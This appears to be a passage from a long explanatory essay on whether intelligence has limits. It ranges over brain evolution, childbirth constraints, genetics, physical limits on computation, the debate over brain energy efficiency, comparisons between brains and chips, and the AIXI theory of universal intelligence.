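The two sides are the gain and loss in offspring from a little more brain. At a physical limit on intelligence, extra tissue would add no ability, so B′(v) would be zero. Selection stops earlier, while B′(v) is still positive, if extra tissue also causes any loss. In the example, if the loss from each increase fell from 5 children to 2, the fourth increase would become worthwhile even though the physics of neurons had not changed.

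A change in costs or benefits can also make brains shrink. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists apparent decreases in birds, bats, elephants and hippopotamuses, some of which probably suited a change in how the animals lived. Human brains have also shrunk, and smaller bodies explain only part of the decline. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate by Hawks that losing about 5 kilograms of body mass would account for a decrease of only 22 millilitres in brain volume.

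### Birth and childhood

A baby with a larger head is harder to deliver. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn used the term "obstetrical dilemma" for the conflict between a wide birth canal and a narrow pelvis suited to walking upright. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* reviews the objections to this idea. Anna Warrener and colleagues tested whether women's wider hips make them less efficient at walking and running, and found no difference between the sexes. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the length of pregnancy depends more on the mother's energy supply than on her pelvis.

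In *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023), Grunstra, Betti and colleagues respond that Warrener's sample was small and consisted of young recreational runners, so it may have excluded women whose hips made running difficult. In a reanalysis of the same data, energy use rose slightly with hip width in women. They add that a wide birth canal also raises the risk that the pelvic floor muscles will fail to hold the organs in place.

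Neanderthal fossils fit this second explanation. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* reports that the parts of the female pelvis that matter for birth are very similar in Neanderthals and modern humans, while the parts that matter for walking differ. The main conflict over the past several hundred thousand years may therefore have been between birth and pelvic floor support.

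Selection can leave some births dangerous even when it works well. *Humans are not unique* describes a model called cliff-edge selection. Larger babies are more likely to survive, until the head no longer fits and the chance of survival drops sharply. Babies vary in size, so if the average is close to the best value, a few will be too large. Making all babies smaller would prevent those deaths but would also weaken many other babies.

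The limit on the mother's energy supply could trigger labour before the baby reaches the size limit set by her pelvis. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* notes that twins are born earlier and lighter than single babies, and triplets earlier and lighter still. Dunsworth proposes that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can provide, at about 2.1 times her normal resting metabolic rate. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, object that this threshold comes from a single study with a small sample.

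*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of newborns' heads with the opening of the mother's pelvis. Humans had the tightest fit among apes, but galagos and squirrel monkeys had tighter fits than humans. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head was larger than the opening as measured on the bones. Many non-human primates are born face first, which presents a smaller part of the head. Even so, 16 per cent of infants in one captive colony of squirrel monkeys were stillborn.

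The birth canal also limits only the newborn's brain, which in humans is around 30 per cent of its adult size. *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation* describes earlier birth, followed by more growth outside the womb, as one way around this limit. A person with an adult brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres could in principle be born with a head no larger than today's. The brain would have to grow about sevenfold after birth instead of three- or fourfold, which would take more food each day or a longer childhood. Parents would then have to feed and protect each child for longer, and might have fewer children. Caesarean sections remove the limit on the newborn's head, so birth cannot set a physical limit on the intelligence of brain tissue.

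### Trade-offs between mental abilities

More of one mental ability can make a person worse in other ways. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig used this to explain why evolution has not just increased attention or memory. Some trade-offs occur within a single task. A stimulant drug may help someone who is easily distracted, but someone who already concentrates well may do worse on it because they become too fixed on one thing. Others occur between tasks. A person who remembers every detail of a conversation may find it harder to pick out the main point, or to forget the conversation if it was painful.

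These examples are good reasons to doubt that a drug could improve a healthy mind in every way, but they are weaker evidence about larger brains because they concern different settings of the same brain. A camera with a sensor of fixed size has to trade sharpness against sensitivity to light, but a larger sensor can improve both. Extra neurons might likewise let one group of cells store details while another extracts the main point, if the animal could supply the energy they need.

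### Similar circuits in distant animals

In Scientific American, Gerhard Roth made a different case for a limit. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals look nothing alike, but Roth said the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events "all have absolutely the same basic arrangement". When separate lineages evolve the same solution, biologists call it convergence, and it often means the solution is hard to improve. Fox concluded that life may have reached "an optimal neural blueprint".

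Convergence is evidence against the idea that each lineage is stuck with an arbitrary layout. The last common ancestor of octopuses and crows lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, so their circuits should differ more if inheritance alone determined them. But both also inherited the same kinds of parts from that ancestor, including spikes, synapses and ion channels. Convergence can therefore show that a layout works well with those parts, but not what would work best in other substrates.

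Some inherited differences have lasted just as long. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensing cells and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes have no blind spot because their fibres run behind the light-sensing cells. Vertebrates have kept theirs, probably because every intermediate step towards removing it would have made vision worse. An inferior arrangement can therefore persist for hundreds of millions of years.

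Roth's examples are also mostly old tasks that nearly every moving animal faces, so selection has had a long time to refine the circuits for them, whereas algebra and long-term planning are much newer. Brains with similar arrangements can also perform very differently, as honeybees and humans do despite the similarities Roth describes. At most, convergence suggests that neurons have few better ways to carry out certain basic operations. A brain could still improve by having more of the same circuits or by combining them differently.

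### How far genetic variation could go

If reproduction rather than physics stopped the growth of intelligence, existing human genetic variants may be enough to raise it further. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued this in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Thousands of variants each seem to raise or lower test scores very slightly, and their effects mostly add up. Everyone carries a mixture of favourable and unfavourable versions, so someone with only the favourable ones should score far above anyone alive.

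The arithmetic is like that of coin tosses. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects, and a person has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the better version of each. The average person carries 5,000 better versions, and the standard deviation is √10,000 ÷ 2, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations.

That number is an extrapolation with almost nothing to support it. Geneticists measure the effects in people who differ by a few standard deviations, and a short piece of a curve can look straight even if the curve flattens later. Two variants that each lengthen dendrites might help separately but take up too much space together. Variants can also have side effects. Breeders have made meat chickens grow several times faster than their ancestors, well outside the original range, but many of the birds develop leg and heart problems. An IQ ranking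 also has no clear meaning 100 standard deviations above average.

It is easier to defend the smaller claim that some improvement is possible on the best combinations chance has produced so far. In the coin example, someone with 5,400 favourable variants, or 54 per cent instead of 50, would be 8 standard deviations above average, which is too rare to expect even once among 8 billion people. Effects would have to stop adding up very early to rule out any improvement.

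### Brain tissue in a dish

Tissue grown in a laboratory doesn't have to pass through a pelvis or find its own food. Researchers can grow brain organoids, small balls of neural tissue, from human stem cells. Without blood vessels, however, oxygen has to seep in from the surface, and cells near the centre use up what reaches them. The largest ball that can keep its centre alive has a radius of

R = √(6DC/M)

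where D is how quickly oxygen diffuses, C is its concentration at the surface and M is how fast the tissue uses it. With typical values for D and C, and oxygen use like that of an adult human brain, R is only about 0.3 millimetres. Immature cells use less oxygen, so organoids can grow to a few millimetres, but their centres often die. Doubling the radius would require the cells to use a quarter as much oxygen.

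Blood vessels would remove this limit, as they do in a living brain. In 2025 Annie Kathuria's team at Johns Hopkins University joined tissue from several brain regions to rudimentary blood vessels. The organoids had 6 to 7 million neurons, about a tenth as many as a mouse brain. To support much larger tissue, such vessels would have to carry a steady flow of oxygen and nutrients to every part of it.

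Computing with living neurons is at a similarly early stage. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simulated game of Pong, and within minutes the cells got better at hitting the ball. In 2025 the company began selling a computer containing living human neurons. These systems use flat cultures that learn simple tasks, so they don't show how intelligent a large piece of cultured tissue could become.

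### What groups add

Joining several brains increases the total number of neurons without enlarging any skull. DeSilva and colleagues argued, as Fox did, that pooling knowledge reduces the need for individual intelligence. They used this to explain the recent decline in human brain size, and compared humans with ants.

The ant evidence is mixed. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that among some ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains. *Shrunken Social Brains?* points out that life in bigger groups is a common explanation for why primate brains grew, so one might have expected human brains to keep growing, or at least stay the same size, after farming began. Timing is also a problem, since Villmoare and Grabowski note that farming and complex societies arose at different times around the world.

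Groups can outperform individuals whatever caused the decline. Averaging several people's estimates reduces error, just as averaging a signal over several axons does. But people with the same education or the same news sources tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of a group of n people, as a share of one person's error, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

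If the correlation between people's errors is 0.25, four people reduce the error to 66 per cent of one person's, and 100 people reduce it to 51 per cent. No group, however large, can get below 50 per cent. Four people with independent errors would reach that level. Beyond a certain size, adding someone who thinks differently helps more than adding many people who think alike.

Dividing work among people is not subject to the same limit. When one mathematician proves a theorem, everyone else can use it without proving it again, and a larger population has more people looking for the next one. But somebody still has to understand how the results fit together. Writing can store far more than one person can read in a lifetime, so a group of any size may be unable to solve a problem that requires one mind to hold many ideas at once.

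## What physics allows any computing material

A computer made of something other than neurons need not be limited by food supply, the size of the birth canal or the properties of ion channels, but it would still use energy, take up space and rely on signals that travel no faster than light. Physics therefore sets some hard limits on every substrate, meaning any material that does computing. The human brain falls short of each limit by a factor of at least a million, but people have long disputed whether it is close to what anyone could build in practice.

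### The heat from erasing a bit

A bit is a choice between two states, such as a switch that is up or down. Erasing it means setting the switch to the same position whatever its position was before, so two different pasts lead to one present. The basic laws of motion never do this to a closed system, because its exact present state always determines its past. The lost difference must therefore end up in the surroundings, as slightly more disorder in the motion of their atoms. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit releases heat of at least

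Q = k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the heat is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

This is so little heat that nobody measured it until 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the experiment. A laser held a tiny bead in a trap with two hollows, one for each value of the bit, and physicists tracked the bead as it moved between them.

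Cooling a computer in a warm room doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit releases a quarter as much heat as at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping that heat into the room to bring the total back to the room-temperature limit. A computer in deep space, at about 3 kelvin, could erase bits with about a hundredth of the energy.

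Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can partly avoid. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of addition. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the sum has erased about 8 bits. If it also keeps one of the two numbers, it can recover the other by subtraction, so it has erased no information and, by Landauer's argument, does not have to release any heat.

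According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Charles Bennett began studying in 1973 how to design algorithms with more reversible steps. A reversible computer can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer into blank memory and then run the calculation backwards to clear its intermediate results. This takes more time and memory. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) explains that it also needs hardware that recovers nearly all the energy in its signals. Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, says that much work remains to show that any of this is practical. Landauer's formula sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but a computer can in principle be designed to use less energy by erasing fewer bits.

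### Operations per second

Energy also limits how fast anything can change. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a minimum time to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that the number of such changes per second is at most

2E/(πħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, gives a limit half as high. A system can switch between two states at the higher rate, but the lower one applies if it must pass through a long series of different states.

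In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², its total energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that rate, the computer would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, and if it filled one litre it would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun. In ordinary matter, nearly all of that energy stays locked in atomic nuclei. A fairer comparison for the brain counts only the roughly 20 joules it uses each second, which would still allow about 10³⁵ operations per second.

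Even limits this high can matter for a task that grows fast enough. Özkural cites Lloyd's estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations, or about 2³⁹⁹. Suppose a learner searches for the rule behind its observations by testing every possible program, starting with the shortest. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs, so the learner could not count on finding a rule longer than about 400 bits, or 50 characters of text. Özkural takes this as a reason to learn step by step, so that each new rule builds on earlier ones.

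### Memory in a given space

A region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. If someone drops a box into a black hole, the box's entropy (its disorder, which counts the information it could hold) disappears from view. Total entropy must not fall, so the black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, has to rise by at least as much. How much the area grows depends on the box's size and energy. From this Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981 that a region of radius R with energy E holds at most

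I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. A brain of 1.4 kilograms, treated as a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, comes out at about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits.

No ordinary material comes close to the memory of Lloyd's one-litre computer, which would hold about 10³¹ bits with all its mass turned into energy. Describing the random arrangement and motion of the molecules in 1.4 kilograms of water takes about 6 × 10²⁶ bits, and nobody knows how to use them as memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses stores about 5 bits, the brain's memory is 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits.

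### The speed of light

No signal can travel faster than light, so crossing the 15-centimetre length of a human brain takes at least 0.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Signals in the fastest axons travel at about 100 metres per second and take 1.5 milliseconds, three million times as long.

The speed of light also limits very large computers. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, longer than many signals take to cross a human brain. Each part of the machine could still compute quickly, but a train of thought that needed the whole machine would be no faster than a person's.

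### How far the brain is from these limits

The table compares the brain with each limit. The first two rows assume that the brain uses 20 watts and has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, where an event is one signal arriving at one synapse.

| | Brain | Hard limit | Limit divided by brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events or bit erasures per second | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ events | 7 × 10²¹ erasures | 7 million to 70 million |
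| Operations per second with 20 joules | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ events | 10³⁵ | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |
| Memory in bits | 5 × 10¹⁴–5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁴² | about 10²⁷ |
| Time for a signal to travel 15 cm | 1.5 ms | 0.5 ns | 3 million times faster |

The first row needs care because a synaptic event is not the same as erasing one bit. Its effect varies with the strength of the synapse, so describing it may take several bits. The receiving neuron adds thousands of these effects together and either fires or does not, which discards most of the information in them. A predictable event carries less than one bit. Even if each event counts as multiplying two 8-bit numbers and erasing all 16 bits, the brain uses at least 400,000 times the minimum energy.

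Physicists also expect a large gap between Landauer's limit and what the brain does. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how much computing power would match the brain. Landauer's limit gives an upper bound, because a brain that uses 20 watts cannot erase more than 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects this bound to be a substantial overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes near the limit, although some other biological processes may be very efficient.

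Lennie estimates that a single spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Each molecule releases roughly 28 times the energy needed to erase a bit, so a spike uses enough energy to erase nearly 70 billion bits. It carries only a few bits of information, though it delivers them to thousands of synapses.

### The case that the brain is nearly as efficient as possible

Jacob Cannell thinks the gap is much smaller for any computer people could realistically build. In his 2022 LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, he concluded that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for a computer of its size.

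Cannell first considered errors caused by heat, which can flip a stored bit. The chance of a flip falls exponentially as the energy separating the bit's two states rises. At room temperature, a separation of 0.1 electronvolts leaves an error rate of about 1 in 100. At 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the rate is about 2 in 10¹⁷. To be reliable, a computer that performs billions of steps per second needs a separation of roughly 1 electronvolt, which is more than 50 times Landauer's minimum.

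He then treated a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, each of which uses this energy to pass on a bit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre of wire (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about what wires on real chips use. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, each carrying about 10 bits per second, so the wiring alone would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

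Synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell treated each synaptic event as a multiplication whose result is the number of charged particles that cross the membrane. Because those particles move partly at random, 8 bits of precision takes about 100,000 of them. The total is then up to about 2 watts, while he put the brain's actual power at about 10 watts.

### What the critics answered

DaemonicSigil objected that not all of a bit's energy has to turn into heat. A heavy weight on a high shelf is hard to dislodge by accident, but someone who lowers it gently can recover most of the energy used to lift it. The same should be possible for a bit stored as a particle in one of two hollows. The device lowers the wall between the hollows, then raises the floor of one slowly enough that the particle has almost always moved to the other before the floor gets high. The device therefore rarely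 wastes energy lifting the particle. The final difference in height can be large enough to make errors extremely rare, while the average heat stays close to k_B T ln 2.

Cannell replied, in the comments on *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that raising and lowering walls means moving other particles, which also takes energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the walls move the same way whatever the bit was, so moving them creates no new information to erase. DaemonicSigil's is the stronger argument about what physics allows. Michael Frank, whose work Cannell had cited, commented that erasure could in theory get closer to Landauer's minimum than conventional designs do, but would take longer. He added that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

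DaemonicSigil pointed out that multiplication does not have to use many particles. The thermodynamic minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. That estimate may be reasonable for something built like a synapse, but it does not apply to multiplication in general.

The most important disagreement is about wires. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that sending a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, all the information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy. He also rejected treating a wire as a row of tiles that each copy the bit. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire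 rises with it. The wire holds one bit rather than 100,000 separate copies, so there are no copying steps to which Landauer's principle would apply.

Byrnes had another explanation for why Cannell's figure matches real chips. Changing a wire's voltage wastes energy in proportion to the wire's capacitance (charge stored per volt) and to the square of the voltage change. Byrnes's assumptions give a capacitance of about 0.09 picofarads per millimetre of wire. If the voltage changes by 0.5 volts for every second bit on average, the loss is about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The change is that large because transistors need about 0.5 volts to switch reliably. The wire itself could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts, which would cut the loss by a factor of roughly 500,000.

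Engineers would need a different kind of switch to use such low voltages. Byrnes describes one option, a tiny mechanical lever that closes a contact. A transistor's voltage acts on one electron at a time, but a lever could carry a charge of 100 electrons, so a hundredth of the voltage would give it the same energy. He considers several low-voltage switches sound in principle but does not expect them to reach commercial chips soon.

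Coaxial cable is a direct counterexample. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the forum user spxtr calculated the losses in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. More than 90 per cent of the power turns into heat, but the rest could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times less than the bottom of Cannell's range. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the more practical example of ordinary 10-gigabit network cable, which uses 2 to 5 watts at each end to send data 100 metres in both directions. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics.

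Neither cable would fit on a chip or in a skull, but a law of physics would have to hold for thick wires too, so the wire model does not set a hard limit. The organiser of the contest, who had offered prizes for checking Cannell's claims, similarly called the model "likely invalid", though he described himself as a layman.

Cannell's chain of tiles describes an axon better than it describes a metal wire, because an axon regenerates its signal along the way. In an unmyelinated fibre 0.3 micrometres wide, a spike lets in roughly 7 million sodium ions per millimetre. Pumping them out takes about 200 femtojoules, or perhaps 70 for each bit the spike carries. That is within Cannell's range, but the reason is the amount of membrane the axon has to recharge. A thinner fibre or a metal wire would use less energy.

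In the comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell accepted that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", meaning machines that discard the energy of their signals. With that qualification, it is plausible but unproven that a machine with the same size and general plan as the brain might not use much less energy. Even if this is true, the brain may still be far from what physics allows, and a machine with more energy might be more intelligent.

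Cannell also argued that heat prevents a brain from being much smaller. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it gave off the same power and lost heat only by radiation. Readers objected that neither brains nor chips cool themselves that way. Blood or water can carry heat to a much larger surface, and one reader calculated that water flowing fast through pipes totalling 100 square centimetres in cross-section could remove about 400 megawatts. Heat makes a small, powerful computer harder to build, but Cannell's calculation does not set a limit on its size.

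### Neurons and chips compared

Nvidia's B200, a processor that data centres widely used for artificial intelligence in 2025, has 208 billion transistors, up to 192 gigabytes of memory and a maximum power of about 1,000 watts, according to its specifications. It can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, where multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations.

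| | Human brain | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching | about 1,000 spikes per second | about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Signal speed | 0.5–100 m/s | about half the speed of light |
| Space per component | cube 1.6 micrometres wide per synapse | square 0.09 micrometres wide per transistor |
| Energy per operation | 0.02–0.2 picojoules per synaptic event | 0.4 picojoules per multiplication and addition |
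| Memory | 60–600 terabytes | 0.19 terabytes |
| Power | about 20 W | about 1,000 W |

The chip switches and sends signals about a million times faster than the brain. Its advantage in component size is smaller than it looks, because a transistor does much less than a synapse. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 2,000 transistors, which at the chip's density would fill a square 4 micrometres wide. A synapse is narrower than that, yet it stores a value, applies it to incoming signals and changes it through learning. Chips are also mostly flat, partly because stacked layers are hard to cool, whereas the brain uses all three dimensions.

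At its peak rate, the chip uses 2 to 20 times as much energy per operation as the brain does per synaptic event, a smaller gap than the familiar comparison between a 20-watt brain and a data centre suggests. Real programs rarely reach that peak because chips spend much of their time and energy fetching data. It is also unclear whether one multiplication accomplishes as much computation as one synaptic event.

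*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could think much faster than people. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while even fast neurons fire about 100 times per second. If the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor steps in sequence, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page offers this as an illustration of what physics permits, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires.

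Cannell objects that memory, rather than switching, would limit such a machine. Suppose a processor has to fetch 10¹⁵ bits describing the brain's connections from memory 3 centimetres away every time it updates its neurons. By his figure for wires, each update would use 3,000 joules, so 100 updates per second would need 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because each synapse stores its own value where it is used. In 2022 he estimated that holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 processors. Together they could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, but not a single copy 1,000 times faster.

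That describes a particular way of building computers. A chip that computed where it stored its data, as the brain does, would avoid most data fetching. Cannell calculated that such a machine, with the brain's efficiency, would use about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. No animal could supply or survive 10 megawatts, but large data centres already use more. Slow computation may therefore suit the brain's 20-watt supply without being a limit on systems with more power.

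Computers can also grow in ways that brains cannot. A signal travelling at half the speed of light crosses a 300-metre building in 2 microseconds, thousands of times faster than most signals cross a brain. Designers can supply power and cooling to each rack separately, whereas a larger brain needs bigger vessels running through its tissue.

Silicon still has room to improve. Each switch of a transistor in the B200 uses about 30 electronvolts if half of the transistors switch in every cycle, or about 150 if only a tenth do, which is probably more realistic. Chips that reached Cannell's 1 electronvolt per reliable switch would therefore be 30 to 150 times as efficient, and going further would mean recovering energy instead of discarding it. Engineers may not reach 1 electronvolt. In 2022 Cannell expected transistors to become perhaps 100 times as dense but their energy use to fall by less than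 a factor of ten. Such a chip would overheat if all its parts ran at once, so some would have to stay switched off.

### Measuring intelligence per joule

Several recent papers propose definitions of intelligence that include energy use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures, both per joule of energy used. The first is how many bits a system learns about the structure of its environment, and the second is how strongly its actions can influence what it later senses.

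For learning, they derive a maximum of

1/(k_B T ln 2) bits per joule

or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ at room temperature. The proof combines an existing inequality about learning and heat with the fact that a system cannot learn more about its environment than its data reveal. It also assumes that the system reuses its memory, so that it eventually has to erase what it stored. Takahashi and Hayashi show that the bound fails without this assumption. A system that receives a supply of blank memory from outside can copy information into it reversibly with almost no heat, because someone else has already paid for the blanking.

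The bound holds under those conditions but hardly constrains brains, since it would allow a 20-watt brain to learn roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, far more than the senses supply. The scores also depend on which features of the environment a tester counts, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend them for comparing systems on the same test.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum. Fagan calls the framework "substrate-neutral" because one formula covers every material, but the minimum it gives depends on the physical process that carries the information. For heat, temperature and Boltzmann's constant set that minimum, while other values would set it for a computer that stored bits in the spin of particles.

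Fagan defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system brings about for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. A system can therefore score highly through leverage as well as thought. If the goal is to empty a reservoir, a timer that opens a dam's gates could score higher than an engineer, because it sets off an enormous amount of work while processing almost no information. Someone must also specify the goal, and the measure covers only systems that store information in stable physical states. Fagan also suggests that gravity arises from the same limits, but this is a hypothesis.

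Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, compares these proposals with one by Perrier, who divides power by a score for intelligent behaviour and uses thermodynamics to set a lower bound on the energy needed. That ratio can only be as good as the behavioural score, which Perrier takes from earlier work. Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, ask the narrower question of when storing an answer takes less energy than working it out again. Their result depends on an assumed minimum for energy multiplied by time.

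Djordjevic himself objects that a system can learn a great deal that is of no use to it. He imagines three learners that see two bits at a time, only one of which shows the right action. The first learns to use the relevant bit, the second memorises both, and the third memorises only the irrelevant one. He counts two erasures per trial for the first and third learners and three for the second, so the minimum energy over eight trials is 16, 24 and 16 times k_B T ln 2, respectively. The first two each learn one useful bit, so the first is 50 per cent more efficient. The third stores as much as the first and uses the same energy, but learns nothing useful.

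Measures of learning per joule also leave out what a system has already learned. As Djordjevic notes, a fully trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on his measure of efficiency, even if it can solve every problem it encounters. He therefore measures ability separately, as the share of environments in which a system succeeds, and his energy formula sets no maximum for that share.

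## Limits that better hardware cannot remove

Djordjevic measures ability as the share of environments in which a system succeeds, which cannot exceed 100 per cent on any hardware. The earlier *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains a formula for a similar idea that covers every environment a computer could simulate. Its maximum is a different kind of limit from a shortage of data, the unpredictability of the weather or the difficulty of a calculation.

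### A formula for intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) repeatedly chooses an action and receives from its environment an observation and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess with fair coins is always one, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

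The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simple environments count most. The Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all computable environments where the total reward never exceeds 1.

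Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned a reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.03. An agent that earned 0.6 in each of the other two would score 0.225. The chess computer Deep Blue would likewise have a very low score, because it can do only one complicated thing.

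The score cannot exceed 1 because the weights add up to at most 1, and so does the total reward in each environment. No agent can score exactly 1, because one of the environments gives no reward whatever the agent does (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

This maximum is a property of the scale, like full marks in an exam, and does not show how far below it humans are. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

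### Why no computer can run the best agent

The highest-scoring agent is called AIXI. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Even AIXI can fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to banknotes one at a time and hands over each note if the player says yes. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will say yes again, not knowing that the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round.

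No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result would mean ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and no general method can identify all of them.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can even make a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is that two actions may be equally good, and a longer calculation brings their estimated values closer together but may never prove that they are equal. If any action close enough to the best will do, a program can make guesses that eventually settle on one, but nobody running it can tell when the guesses have settled.

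Computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to the maximum score if later rewards count for less. Such an agent could use a table of AIXI's responses to everything that might happen in the first thousand steps. After that, it could act at random, because the remaining rewards would hardly affect the score. The table is finite, but no general method can fill in such tables.

In this theory, intelligence has a maximum, and known methods for approximating AIXI get closer to it with more computing power. But Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence.

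### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language of the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs in the theory. If that language had a short built-in command for chess, chess would count as a simple environment and Deep Blue's score would rise. Switching languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a 20-bit change can alter an environment's weight by a factor of a million.

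Leike and Hutter used this freedom to give AIXI a score near zero. They constructed scales that put almost all the weight, say 99.9 per cent, on one environment. There, the first action AIXI would choose leads to no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to the full reward. With that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some reference machine.

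A bad reference machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly, for example by making it almost certain that departing from a fixed routine would end all reward. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects even a modest reward, and never discovers that the danger was imaginary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding deliberate exploration, but Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

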